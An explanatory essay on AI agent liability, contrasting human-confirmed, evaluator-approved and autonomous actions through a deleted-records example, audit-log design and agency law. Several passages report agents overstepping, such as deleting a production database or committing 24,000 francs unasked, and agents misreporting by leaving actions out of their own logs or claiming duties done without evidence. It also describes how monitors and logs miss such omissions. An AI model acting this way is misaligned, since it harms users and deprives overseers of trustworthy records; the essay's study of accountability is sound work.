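# Should liability for an AI agent's act depend on who approved it?

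## What happens when an AI agent acts, and who could be held liable

An AI agent is software that plans steps and acts through tools towards a goal someone set. Most current agents pair a large language model, which produces the plan, with ordinary program code that carries it out by searching a database, sending an email or deleting a file. Businesses use them to write software, deal with customers and handle routine office work. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent acts directly, so its mistakes may cost someone money before anyone notices.

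An AI agent is not a person in law and cannot be made to pay, so a victim has to look for a human being or a company behind it. A person may have confirmed the harmful action, another AI model may have passed it, or nobody may have checked it at all. Software can record which of these happened. That entry is the action's *approval status*. It forms part of a longer record, the action's *decision provenance*, which shows whose instruction lay behind the action, what information went into it and which checks it went through. Whether legal responsibility should turn on the approval status is unsettled, and judges have had little chance to settle it: very few cases about AI liability have reached the courts, according to Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

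### From instruction to effect

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a task as a timeline. A user gives an instruction. The AI agent breaks it into sub-goals, then repeats a loop: it selects a tool, runs it, evaluates the result and, if necessary, revises the sub-goals. If a user asks for the cheapest flight to a conference, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, pay by card and book the flight without further instruction. On any pass through the loop, the agent can depart from what the user meant, what the developer intended, or both.

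In each turn, the language model can only request an action, such as deleting a file. It does this by writing a tool call, which names a tool and what to do with it, such as the delete command and the address of a folder. Separate code receives the tool call and runs it. If there is a check, it happens after the model writes the tool call and before the code runs it.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings that determine how actions are checked in Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programmers. In Manual mode, the program stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions and allows or blocks them. In bypassPermissions mode, almost everything runs unchecked. Ordinary interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, so if a new user changes nothing, the second model does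 most of the checking.

These settings correspond to the three approval statuses. An action is *human-confirmed* if the program showed that specific action to a person, who accepted it before it ran. It is *evaluator-approved* if an automated checker, usually another AI model, approved that specific action before it ran. It is *autonomous* if it ran without a check of that specific action, whether under a general permission or none.

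The word "particular" excludes general permissions, so if someone told the program last month to allow every command of a certain type, a command that runs under that permission today is autonomous. Standing permissions like this are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions. Claude Code also has a middle setting that allows file edits, and most deletions inside the working folder, without a prompt. A user could easily choose it for convenience without thinking of it as turning anything off.

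"Autonomous" here describes a single action, though writers often use the word for a whole system. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gathers the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials. It defines autonomy as the degree to which a system operates without human intervention between instruction and outcome. A system that is very autonomous by this definition can still produce a human-confirmed action if it stops to ask before that one step.

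The word "approved" can also mislead. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a feature of the coding tool Cursor that checks proposed code changes against criteria the user configured once, then records the result as an approval. Cursor's terms leave the user responsible for evaluation. On an ordinary reading of the contract, this is consistent with the feature, because a user who delegates the evaluation stays responsible for it. But someone who later sees only "approved" in the log could assume that a person had reviewed the change.

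### The deleted booking records

A small firm manages cloud storage for several business clients. An employee tells the firm's AI agent to tidy up the storage. The agent lists the folders, sorts them and proposes a command that deletes a folder holding a client's booking records. The command runs, and the client loses €100,000.

The folder, the command and the loss stay the same in three versions of the story:

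1. The program showed the employee the delete command, and the employee clicked "approve". The deletion was human-confirmed.
2. An automated evaluator, which came with the product, passed the command. No person saw it. The deletion was evaluator-approved.
3. The employee had switched the checks off beforehand, and the command simply ran. The deletion was autonomous.

The accident is plausible, since IMDA's paper mentions a coding AI agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. Each version of the example is simplified, though, because it has only one approval status. Claude Code can draw up a plan and wait for the user to accept it, and one of the user's options is to accept the plan and start auto mode. The employee might accept a plan to "remove folders nobody has opened for a year" and never see the command that deletes the bookings. The employee would then have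 approved the plan, but nobody would have approved that step. People seem to treat plans and single steps differently. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, though some of that gap must exist because most single requests are harmless.

The approval status can also change without anyone choosing it. If the evaluator in auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. *Operational Agency* (2026) points to commercial tools in which one instruction starts a team of subordinate AI agents whose actions no user individually confirms. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at a Harvard research centre, on tasks that spread across thousands of agents. Approval status should therefore be assigned to each action rather than to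 a whole task. Yao likewise classifies stages of an interaction, rather than entire incidents, by how far the user and the AI agent were working to a common plan.

### The parties

IMDA lists seven kinds of party, including separate suppliers of tools and of platforms for building agents. Five are enough to discuss the example of the deleted records. The model developer and the product maker are both developers, but they control different things.

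| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Training, safety testing, limits on what the model will do |
| Product maker | The company that built the AI agent around the model | Which tools the AI agent has, whether a check exists, what an approval prompt shows |
| Deployer | The small firm | Which jobs the AI agent gets, which storage it can reach, the rules for staff |
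| User | The employee | The wording of the instruction, the click, the settings |
| Injured third party | The client | Very little, beyond keeping a copy of its own records |

One company can fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does with its Claude models and Claude Code. The chain can also be more complicated than the table shows. Srinivasan (2026) argues that current legal frameworks assume a single line from developer to deployer to user, and that this assumption already fails when a business combines AI agents from several providers.

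The table also shows that more than one party usually determines an act's approval status. The employee responds to the prompt, but the product maker decided whether it would appear and how much it would show, and the firm decided whether staff could switch prompts off.

### The kinds of liability

The client has a contract with the firm, so its lawyer would start there. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how existing English law would treat unintended harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, whose statement of July 2026 binds no court. The UKJT expects contract to be the main way of allocating liability within an AI supply chain, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). But a contract ordinarily binds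 only the people who made it. The client has no contract with the product maker or the model developer, so a claim against either would need rules that apply between parties without a contract.

*Fault-based liability* requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Its usual form is negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists four elements of negligence in English law: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant fell short of the required standard, this failure caused the loss, and the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. Negligence is also the general default in American law, according to an article in Lawfare. If nobody broke a contract or was careless, the client generally bears the €100,000 loss.

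*Strict liability* does not require proof of carelessness, but the claimant must still prove other facts, typically that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes this kind of liability for defective products. Such regimes tend to apply narrowly. In England, Whittaker notes, the existing statute probably covers AI only inside a physical product such as a robot, which would exclude an AI agent that tidies cloud storage.

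*Vicarious liability* is liability for someone else's wrong, typically an employer's for an employee's. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* explains that an employer can be liable without doing anything wrong itself, but only for wrongs within the scope of the employee's job (Geistfeld 2024). The UKJT's view is that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong. The three versions therefore differ a little. If the employee was careless in clicking "approve" or in switching the checks off, the firm is liable for that carelessness. If the evaluator passed the command, no human did wrong at that step, and the client has to find earlier carelessness, perhaps in the decision to give the AI agent any access to client records.

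When several parties each broke a duty and contributed to a single harm, an English court may accept that each "materially contributed" to it, even if no one contribution was enough on its own or strictly necessary. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT sees no reason in principle why this approach should not apply to AI. The victim can also be partly to blame. A client that kept no copy of its own records might receive less than the full €100,000. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT as saying that contributory negligence, meaning the victim's own share of fault, "can reduce but not extinguish liability".

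The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In most civil cases the claimant must prove the case "by a preponderance of evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Burden of Proof*. That is difficult for a client who has never seen the logs or the code. A *rebuttable presumption* can help, because the court assumes a fact until the other side disproves it. The New York State Unified Court System's *Presumptions Civil* describes the traditional form, in which proof of one fact obliges the court to infer another "unless and until" someone disproves the inference. A legislature could, for instance, tell courts to presume carelessness from a log entry showing that the checks were off. The firm could still win, but it would have to provide evidence that it was not careless.

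### Paying the victim and sharing the loss

People who argue about liability for AI often confuse the question of who owes the client €100,000 with the question of how the firm, the product maker and the model developer divide that sum among themselves. The client has no stake in the second question once somebody has paid.

An English hospital trust that uses another company's AI diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool, even if the trust took all reasonable steps, the UKJT concludes. The trust would pay the patient and then seek a contribution from the tool's developer under a 1978 Act, as A&O Shearman explains. The right of a defendant who has paid the victim to recover a share from others responsible is called *recourse*. The EU directive on defective products includes a similar right, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

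Suppose a court holds the firm and the product maker liable for the deleted records and puts 70% of the blame on the firm. Under joint and several liability, a common rule for such cases, the client may collect the whole €100,000 from either of them. If it collects from the firm, the firm can claim €30,000 from the product maker. If the product maker has gone bankrupt, the firm, rather than the client, bears the €30,000 loss. The product's terms of use may also make the firm responsible for everything the AI agent does. The firm may then recover nothing from the product maker, unless the law limits such terms. The client still keeps its money, because it never agreed to those terms.

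Members of IMDA's working group discussed a regime of this kind, in which one designated party would compensate the victim first and then seek contributions from the others. The victim would not have to take part in the slow technical dispute over whose component failed. The members expected that it would be difficult to choose the designated party, and they did not agree on whether strict liability suits AI agents at all.

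Approval status could affect either question, with very different results for the client. A legislature could give the client the same claim in all three versions and let the record affect only how the firm and the product maker split liability. If it instead made the client's claim depend on the record, someone else's click or setting would determine whether the client could recover the €100,000.

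## The approval record and what it can prove

If the client's €100,000 depended on whether the log lists the deletion as confirmed by a human, the lawyers on both sides would first argue about who wrote the entry, whether anyone could have changed it afterwards, and whether it covers this deletion or only the task in general. Computer scientists were working on such questions well before anyone sold AI agents.

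### Where decision provenance comes from

The provenance of a piece of data is where it came from, what happened to it and who was involved. Scientists keep records of provenance so that others can repeat their computations. In *PROV-DM*, Moreau and Missier (2013) set out a common vocabulary for provenance on behalf of the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes technical standards for the web.

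The vocabulary has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file. An *activity* happens over time and uses, changes or produces entities. An *agent* is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, including people, companies and running software, whether or not the law would call them agents. In the example of the deleted booking records, the folder is an entity, the deletion is an activity, and the employee, the firm and the AI agent are all agents. A record can also link an activity to a plan, such as the plan to remove folders nobody has opened for a year. When one agent acts for another, the one it acts for "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". That phrase defines a data field and has no legal force, and it does not specify how much responsibility remains.

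In *Decision Provenance* (2018), Singh, Cobbe and Norval applied these methods to automated decisions in chains of connected systems run by different organisations. In such chains, a faulty sensor in one system can cause a bad decision in another that nobody can trace back to the sensor. They wanted to record what passed between the systems, whereas much research at the time tried to explain the inner workings of algorithms. The records would show which data went into a decision, how each system processed it, what followed and which organisations took part. They expected such records to help identify the organisation liable for a harm. They also expected operators to use the records to show that they had acted properly, which gives a firm a reason to design its records to support its own defence.

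### What an approval record should contain

An approval record is the part of an action's decision provenance that concerns the check. Suppose the employee confirmed the deletion. A useful entry, invented here, might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Delete folder `/clients/harbour/bookings` and its contents |
| Approver | Account `j.meyer`, signed in |
| What the approver saw | "Delete folder 'bookings' (2,114 files)?" |
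| Time | Approved 10:41:07, run 10:41:09 |
| Policy version | Storage rules, version 4: a person confirms every deletion |
| Permission in force | Grant 2207: delete this folder, once, before 11:00 |

The *arguments* are the details that complete a command, in this case the folder to delete. If an evaluator had passed the command, the approver field would hold the evaluator's name and version, and the next field would hold the text the product gave the evaluator to read. If nobody had checked the command, the approver field would be empty. The permission field would then matter most, because it would show which setting let the command run, who chose it and when.

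In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that if a rule depends on a field that the log never captures, nobody can tell from the log whether the AI agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. In their example, a policy check blocks an AI agent's first email. The agent rewrites the email and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule or found a way round it.

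The policy version matters because rules change. Salas (2026) points out in *Correct Is Not Governed* that an AI agent can choose the right action while relying on a draft policy or an expired waiver, and a log of outcomes would not reveal the mistake.

Draft standards ask for only some of these fields. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. One draft written for it, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), lists seven items that an audit log must contain, including the AI agent's identity, the user it acts for, the action requested and the time. The list omits the action's arguments, so a log could meet the minimum and show that an AI agent sent an email without showing to whom, a gap that Zhao (2026) criticises in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The list also omits what the approver saw.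 Another IETF draft, *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), partly addresses this second omission. An optional feature lets the AI agent attach a reference to the user's original instruction, which the system can display when it asks for consent and keep for later audit.

### Testing a claim about approvals

Companies make broad statements about their AI agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao's paper asks what it would take to check one. The statement must first name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor and the company settle all this before anyone looks at the records, much as accountants do before an audit. Three verdicts are then possible:

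- **Contradicted**: the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported**: the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable**: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao applies this to an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's broad statement becomes the narrower claim that every email with an attachment that the AI agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out. Three separate systems keep records: the AI agent's own log, an *authorisation server* that records the permissions people grant, and a mail gateway that records every delivery. The paper then considers five states of the evidence.

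| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable: settings do not show what the AI agent sent |
| B | The server shows a person approving a recipient and a file, and the gateway shows delivery of that file four seconds later | This email complied, but the claim about March needs every other email checked too |
| C | The AI agent's log shows a click in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission for the email | The claim about March is contradicted |
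| D | The AI agent's log names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is missing | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The AI agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway's log shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state D the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage. A person may have approved the email during that hour, so an auditor who reported a violation would be guessing. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. The law might be stricter, since a firm should not gain by losing its records. European liability law has rules on missing evidence.

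Even where an auditor would call the question of approval undecidable, a civil judge needs only to find approval more likely than not, and could infer it from the firm's usual practice or from what the employee says. The firm's task is also easier in court because the judge would be looking at a single deletion rather than a month of emails. The client's task may be harder, because proving from the logs that nobody approved the deletion would require a complete log of approvals for the relevant period. The approval might be missing from an incomplete one.

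### Why a click is not yet an authorisation

In State C, the email broke the policy even though the log shows a click under a named user's account. The reason is where the click took place.

Many business systems use a standard called OAuth to separate the program that wants to act from the program that gives permission. The AI agent asks the authorisation server for access. The server checks who the user is, asks for approval if necessary, and issues a *grant*, a permission that other systems can verify. In state C the user clicked in the AI agent's own chat window and the server never issued a grant. Kasselman and colleagues write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". In their design, the click has to lead to a grant from the server, for instance through a notification on the user's phone. They admit that the existing protocol does not work well when the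 AI agent needs approval halfway through a task. An IETF working group had adopted their proposal by September 2026, but it is still a draft and creates no legal duty.

The separation protects against two problems. First, the chat window both displays the question and records the answer, so if that program is faulty or an attacker has taken it over, it could log a click that nobody made. Second, unless the log preserves the arguments, nobody can show later that the employee agreed to delete the bookings folder rather than the one next to it. A grant that names an email's recipient and identifies its attachment covers only that email. Binding the authorisation to the arguments in this way is one of Zhao's three conditions for supporting a claim about approvals.

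Under P-7, a person can approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. Zhao prefers this to a prompt for every step, because constant prompts may encourage people to trust the machine too much.

All this concerns authorisation in the technical sense. In law, an employee who actually clicked may well have authorised the deletion, even without a grant. The email in state C broke P-7 because P-7 requires a grant. If the policy had required only a click, the same email might have complied, but the firm's only evidence would have been the AI agent's own log.

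### Logs that the AI agent writes about itself

Another of Zhao's conditions is an independent record, one that neither the AI agent nor the team running it can write or alter. The argument for it compares two versions of March. In both, the AI agent's log lists two emails, each with a valid grant, but in one version the agent also sent a third email with no grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only that log can't tell the two versions apart and must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". The mail gateway solves this particular problem because its log shows the third email.

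The proof depends on three generous assumptions: that the independent systems are accurate, that the AI agent may omit actions but never invents them, and that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's owner. The last would be false if a colleague gave the approval from the owner's unlocked computer.

Zhao also cites an experiment on the log that an AI agent's surrounding program keeps about itself. The experimenters planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A tamper-evident seal on that log detected none, while a log kept outside the program detected all 28. Salas found a related weakness in small, artificial tests of an office workflow. An AI agent reported completing six duties, although one lacked the required evidence. A workflow that relied on the agent's report closed the job, while one that required separate evidence for each duty kept it open.

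Ordinary code around the language model usually writes the log, not the model itself. The product maker or the deployer controls that code, and either could be a defendant. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore proposes that the user's system, the AI agent and each outside service keep separate records, linked by shared identifiers. The outside service would record the request it received, not the AI agent's account of it.

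For the deleted bookings, the cloud storage provider probably has such a record. It could show which account deleted the folder and when, but not whether the employee clicked "approve", because that click happened inside the firm's AI product. So the independent evidence is likely to be stronger on the deletion, which nobody disputes, than on the approval.

### Hash chains, signatures and missing events

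Vendors sometimes describe their logs as tamper-proof. This usually refers to two techniques. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 2, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. To hide the change, the forger must update entry 3, which breaks its link to entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

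Somebody who controls the whole log can rewrite the chain of fingerprints. Giving an outsider the latest fingerprint from time to time exposes this, because a rewritten chain no longer matches the outsider's copy. A *digital signature* adds proof that the holder of a particular secret key signed an entry and that nobody has changed it since.

These techniques protect a log's *integrity*, meaning that its entries have not changed since they were written, but they do not establish its *completeness*. A hash chain with an outside checkpoint can catch someone who removes an entry later. But if the program never writes an entry for an email, the chain still links the remaining entries and every signature is valid. The last of Zhao's three conditions is to keep integrity and completeness separate, and state E shows why this matters. The AI agent's log passes every test, yet the gateway delivered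 an email that is not in the log. The AI agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Few AI agents have even this limited protection. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Speed is a poor reason to omit such records, because in their tests checking each action before it ran and keeping a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

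### Finding the step that went wrong

Even if the log is complete and genuine, someone still has to work out which step caused the loss. The AI agent might have put the bookings folder on a list of abandoned folders at step 12, with no check, and asked the employee to confirm the deletion at step 40. The deletion was human-confirmed, but the sorting was autonomous. Which status should count depends on which step contained the error.

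Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how hard it is to identify which AI agent caused a failure and at which step. Their dataset, Who&When, holds 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together on research questions. For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours in all, and they were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their answers. The researchers then gave the logs to language models. The best results, published in May 2025, were 53.5% accuracy in naming the right agent and 14.2% in finding the right step.

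Those figures are old, and methods have improved. In August 2026, *ASCon* (2026), which presents a model built for this job, reported 81.58% accuracy in identifying the responsible AI agent and 63.90% in identifying the step, though on different test data. In October, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) raised the best step-level scores on the two parts of Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method traces how a mistake spreads from one step to the next, to avoid selecting a later step that only passed the mistake on. By *ASCon*'s figures, more than a third of the steps identified are still wrong, which makes them a weak basis for deciding who is liable.

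Naming only the earliest decisive error is also a convention that suits engineers who want to repair a system. In the example, either correct sorting at step 12 or refusing the deletion at step 40 would have saved the records, and a court can hold more than one party responsible.

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) try to build a record that supports that kind of judgement. Each participant, human or machine, signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals the messages in batches under a shared fingerprint that the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator can all hold. After an accident, the software discards commands whose effects never reached the harm. It then reruns the events without each remaining command to see whether the harm would still have happened, and gives each participant a grade of responsibility between 0 and 1.

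The verdict assesses duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as negligence law does, so it distinguishes involvement from fault. An employee who confirmed the deletion of a folder is involved, because the folder would not have been deleted if they had refused, but they may have followed all the firm's rules. In tests on teams of language models solving mathematics problems, *Audita* had about a third of the error of a language model acting as judge when assigning responsibility. It assigned no fault in simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, whereas the language-model judges always assigned fault to someone.

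The citations also help reveal missing entries. If a message cites an earlier one that is absent, the software widens its range of uncertainty instead of clearing anyone. But the guarantees assume that participants influence each other only through recorded messages, that nobody steals a signing key, and that investigators can rerun the system exactly. A spoken instruction would leave no trace in the record. Many commercial models can't be rerun exactly, because they run on the developer's servers and can answer the same request differently each time. For those models, Du and Chen can offer only statistical evidence. They intend the result to inform a legal judgement, not to replace one.

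### What the approver understood

Even a perfect record would not show what the approver understood, which matters a great deal to a claim of carelessness. The entry for the bookings folder could preserve the exact question on the screen, the account, the grant and the time of the click, yet the employee might still have believed that the folder was a spare copy. According to Zhao, no log can capture the approver's understanding or intention, because a click and a grant both record only that someone accepted.

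Better logging could help a little in establishing whether the employee read the prompt. If the prompt had been open for only one second when the employee accepted it, a judge might infer that the employee hadn't read it. But an employee who knew the folders well might have needed only a second. To find out, the court would have to ask the employee, who would be answering months later and might have a job at stake.

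## Agency law and acts the user never authorised

Suppose an undisputed log shows that no person saw the command that deleted the client's bookings. The firm will probably say that it never authorised the deletion. Employers have long said the same about the acts of clerks and salesmen. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has rules for deciding when that defence succeeds.

In the United States, the usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 2006. The Restatement does not bind courts, but they often follow it.

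### Why a program is not a legal agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines legal agency in §1.01 as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees to be represented by the legal agent, who accepts the task and remains under the principal's control. Companies count as persons because they can hold rights and owe duties. Because programs can do neither, comment e to §1.04 classes them as instruments of the people who use them.

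DeMott, a law professor who was the Restatement's Reporter (chief drafter), compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences for the user under agency law are the same as with any other faulty machine.

This stops the firm from blaming the AI agent as though it were someone else. But people are not automatically liable for everything their machines do, so to recover the €100,000, the client would still have to prove carelessness or find a rule of strict liability that applies.

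Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that comment e describes the position "at present". Powell thinks the drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and wants the law to grant personhood to systems that can cope with unforeseen situations. Personhood would do little for the client unless the system also had money or insurance.

For now, the rest of agency law applies to AI agents only by analogy. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recommends using it that way, as a list of problems for software engineers to solve. The analogy also provides a way to test the approval status, by asking whether "human-confirmed" or "autonomous" would answer the questions a court asks about a human assistant.

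### What the firm authorised

A legal agent has *actual authority* (§2.01) to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. This authority includes steps that nobody mentioned (§2.02). Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The boss set no budget, so the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150.

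A court could ask how a reasonable assistant would have understood an instruction given to an AI agent, though it can't sensibly ask what the agent believed. An assistant told to tidy up the storage might well delete duplicates and temporary files, but most would ask before deleting a client's booking records.

If the employee had the power to decide such things and confirmed the deletion, the firm communicated its wishes about this specific folder. The employee's private belief that the folder was a spare copy would not undo the authority, though it could still matter between the firm and the product maker. Under §8.06, when a human legal agent asks a principal to agree to something disloyal, the agreement is ineffective unless the legal agent disclosed the material facts. A court could apply a similar rule to a product whose prompt omitted the fact that no other copy existed.

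An evaluator's pass adds much less authority. The evaluator is another program, so it is another instrument, and its output is not a communication from the firm. The firm communicated earlier, when it chose the evaluator and set its rules. If those rules allowed the agent to delete any folder untouched for a year, the authority to delete such a folder came from that rule.

An autonomous action can be fully authorised too. DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that a principal can consent to representation in general, without consenting to each deal separately. A firm that tells its AI agent to delete temporary files every night has authorised those deletions, although nobody checks them. An evaluator may also approve a deletion that no reasonable assistant would have thought permitted, so an action's approval status does not determine whether it was authorised.

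When a human agent exceeds their authority, the law can make them pay. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent with a $100 limit who spends $150 and owes the $50 difference. Software has no assets, so the user bears the overspend unless a supplier reimburses them.

*Apparent authority* (§2.03) protects outsiders by binding a principal when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. DeMott contrasts two cases. In one, Thomas Edison's recording company sent a representative to hire singers, with secret orders to promise payment only out of the revenue from their recitals. He promised ordinary fees, and the court held the company to them. In the other, a man bought scrap railcars with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller lost its suit against a company that had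 given the buyer an email address at its domain, because an email address is too little evidence of what its holder may buy.

A business that puts an AI agent in charge of its purchasing looks more like Edison's company, and a secret internal rule requiring human approval would not protect it. Outsiders don't see the approval log, so whether a person approved an order normally makes no difference to them. It might if the business had announced that a person confirms every large order. (Whether software can form a contract is a separate question.) Apparent authority is little help to the client in the example, which lost its records without relying on any appearance of authority.

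### Approval after the event

A principal can also accept an act afterwards. Section 4.01(1) defines *ratification* as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which has the same effect as if the principal had authorised the act from the start, according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*. A click before the deletion is therefore not ratification. The doctrine matters when nobody confirmed the action and someone at the firm finds out later.

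Suppose the storage provider keeps deleted folders for thirty days. A manager reads the log the next morning, sees that the client's bookings are gone, and decides to leave them deleted because storage is expensive. That looks like ratification, whatever approval status the log shows. A manager who never opened the log has not ratified the deletion, because ratification requires knowledge of all the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act.

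The approval must also cover a specific act. DeMott describes a lawyer who settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's fund for such victims. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's payment, but the court would not accept this without more facts. Approval given through a button marked "approve all of today's actions", above a list of 400 entries, would have a similar weakness. Silence or keeping a benefit can count as consent only if the circumstances justify that inference.

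American victims often use ratification against employers, and it can expose an employer to punitive damages. Section 4.03 creates a technical obstacle with AI agents because it allows ratification only of an act by someone who was, or claimed to be, a legal agent. A federal appeals court applied that limit in a case about unauthorised advertising texts, where the plaintiff said that five other companies had ratified the sender's message. A program is not a legal agent, so on a strict reading the manager has nothing to ratify. A court would probably treat the decision to leave the folder deleted as the manager's own careless act, and reach much the same result.

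### Employees and supervision

An employer is liable for the torts, or civil wrongs, that employees commit within the scope of employment (§7.07). This liability cannot cover an AI agent's own conduct, as the UKJT concluded for English law, but it does cover employees who work with the agent. An act falls outside the scope of employment only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An employee who breaks a company rule by switching off the checks to finish the tidying before lunch is still doing the firm's work. If that was careless, the rule does not protect the firm from liability.

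Section 7.05 also makes a principal liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent. Under ordinary negligence law, a court can ask the same questions about a machine, such as why the firm chose the product and why it gave the product access to client records. Whether a person approved the act is useful evidence, but only a starting point. If an employee confirmed a deletion, that may show good supervision, or it may show that the firm gave one tired employee 300 approval prompts a day. Whether granting autonomy is itself negligent depends on much more than agency law.

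### Yao's framework

Yao, whose timeline of a task appeared earlier, proposes a more direct use of the log. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people acting together, in which they share a goal, make plans that depend on each other's, and adjust to what the other does. Yao does not think AI systems really have such commitments, but uses the account to find where a shared plan failed, and then takes the rule from the law on human relationships. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction, the second of which has two forms.

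| Interaction | What marks it | Human parallel | Who answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step | None | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings |
| Joint planning, AI agent acts | The person sets the goal, the AI agent picks the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The user, for means it controlled or knowingly approved; otherwise the developer or deployer |
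| Joint planning, person acts | The AI system recommends, the person carries it out | A professional relying on a specialist | Depends on whether the product showed its uncertainty and whether the person checked |
| Autonomous drift | The AI agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | An employee on a "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

An independent contractor, such as a builder, agrees to produce a result and decides how to produce it. The customer is generally not liable for the builder's careless methods. A *frolic* is an employee's substantial departure from work for private reasons, such as taking the delivery van to visit a friend in another town. The employer is not vicariously liable for an accident on that trip. The employer stays liable if the employee makes only a small deviation, called a *detour*.

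To sort a case, a court would ask four questions about the harmful step, each of which Yao thinks the log can answer:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of declared sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the AI agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Steps that are irreversible, affect outsiders, have legal consequences or fall outside the user's ordinary environment all count.

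The second question distinguishes the contractor from the frolic. A bad or forbidden step is not drift if the AI agent took it as a means to the user's goal. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao classes this as joint planning, since the sponsorship was a route to Davos. Heyneman would be responsible for it only if he controlled or knowingly approved that route. The fourth question determines whether the product should have stopped to ask, but doesn't affect the classification.

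Yao's scheme puts the deleted bookings in the same category in all three versions. The employee set a goal, the listing and sorting connect it to the deletion, and the AI agent had permission to delete. The deletion was irreversible and harmed an outsider. If the employee confirmed it after a clear prompt, the user knowingly approved the means. If an evaluator passed it or nothing checked it, the product failed to request confirmation when it should have. So who approved the deletion matters, but only within a category that other facts have already fixed.

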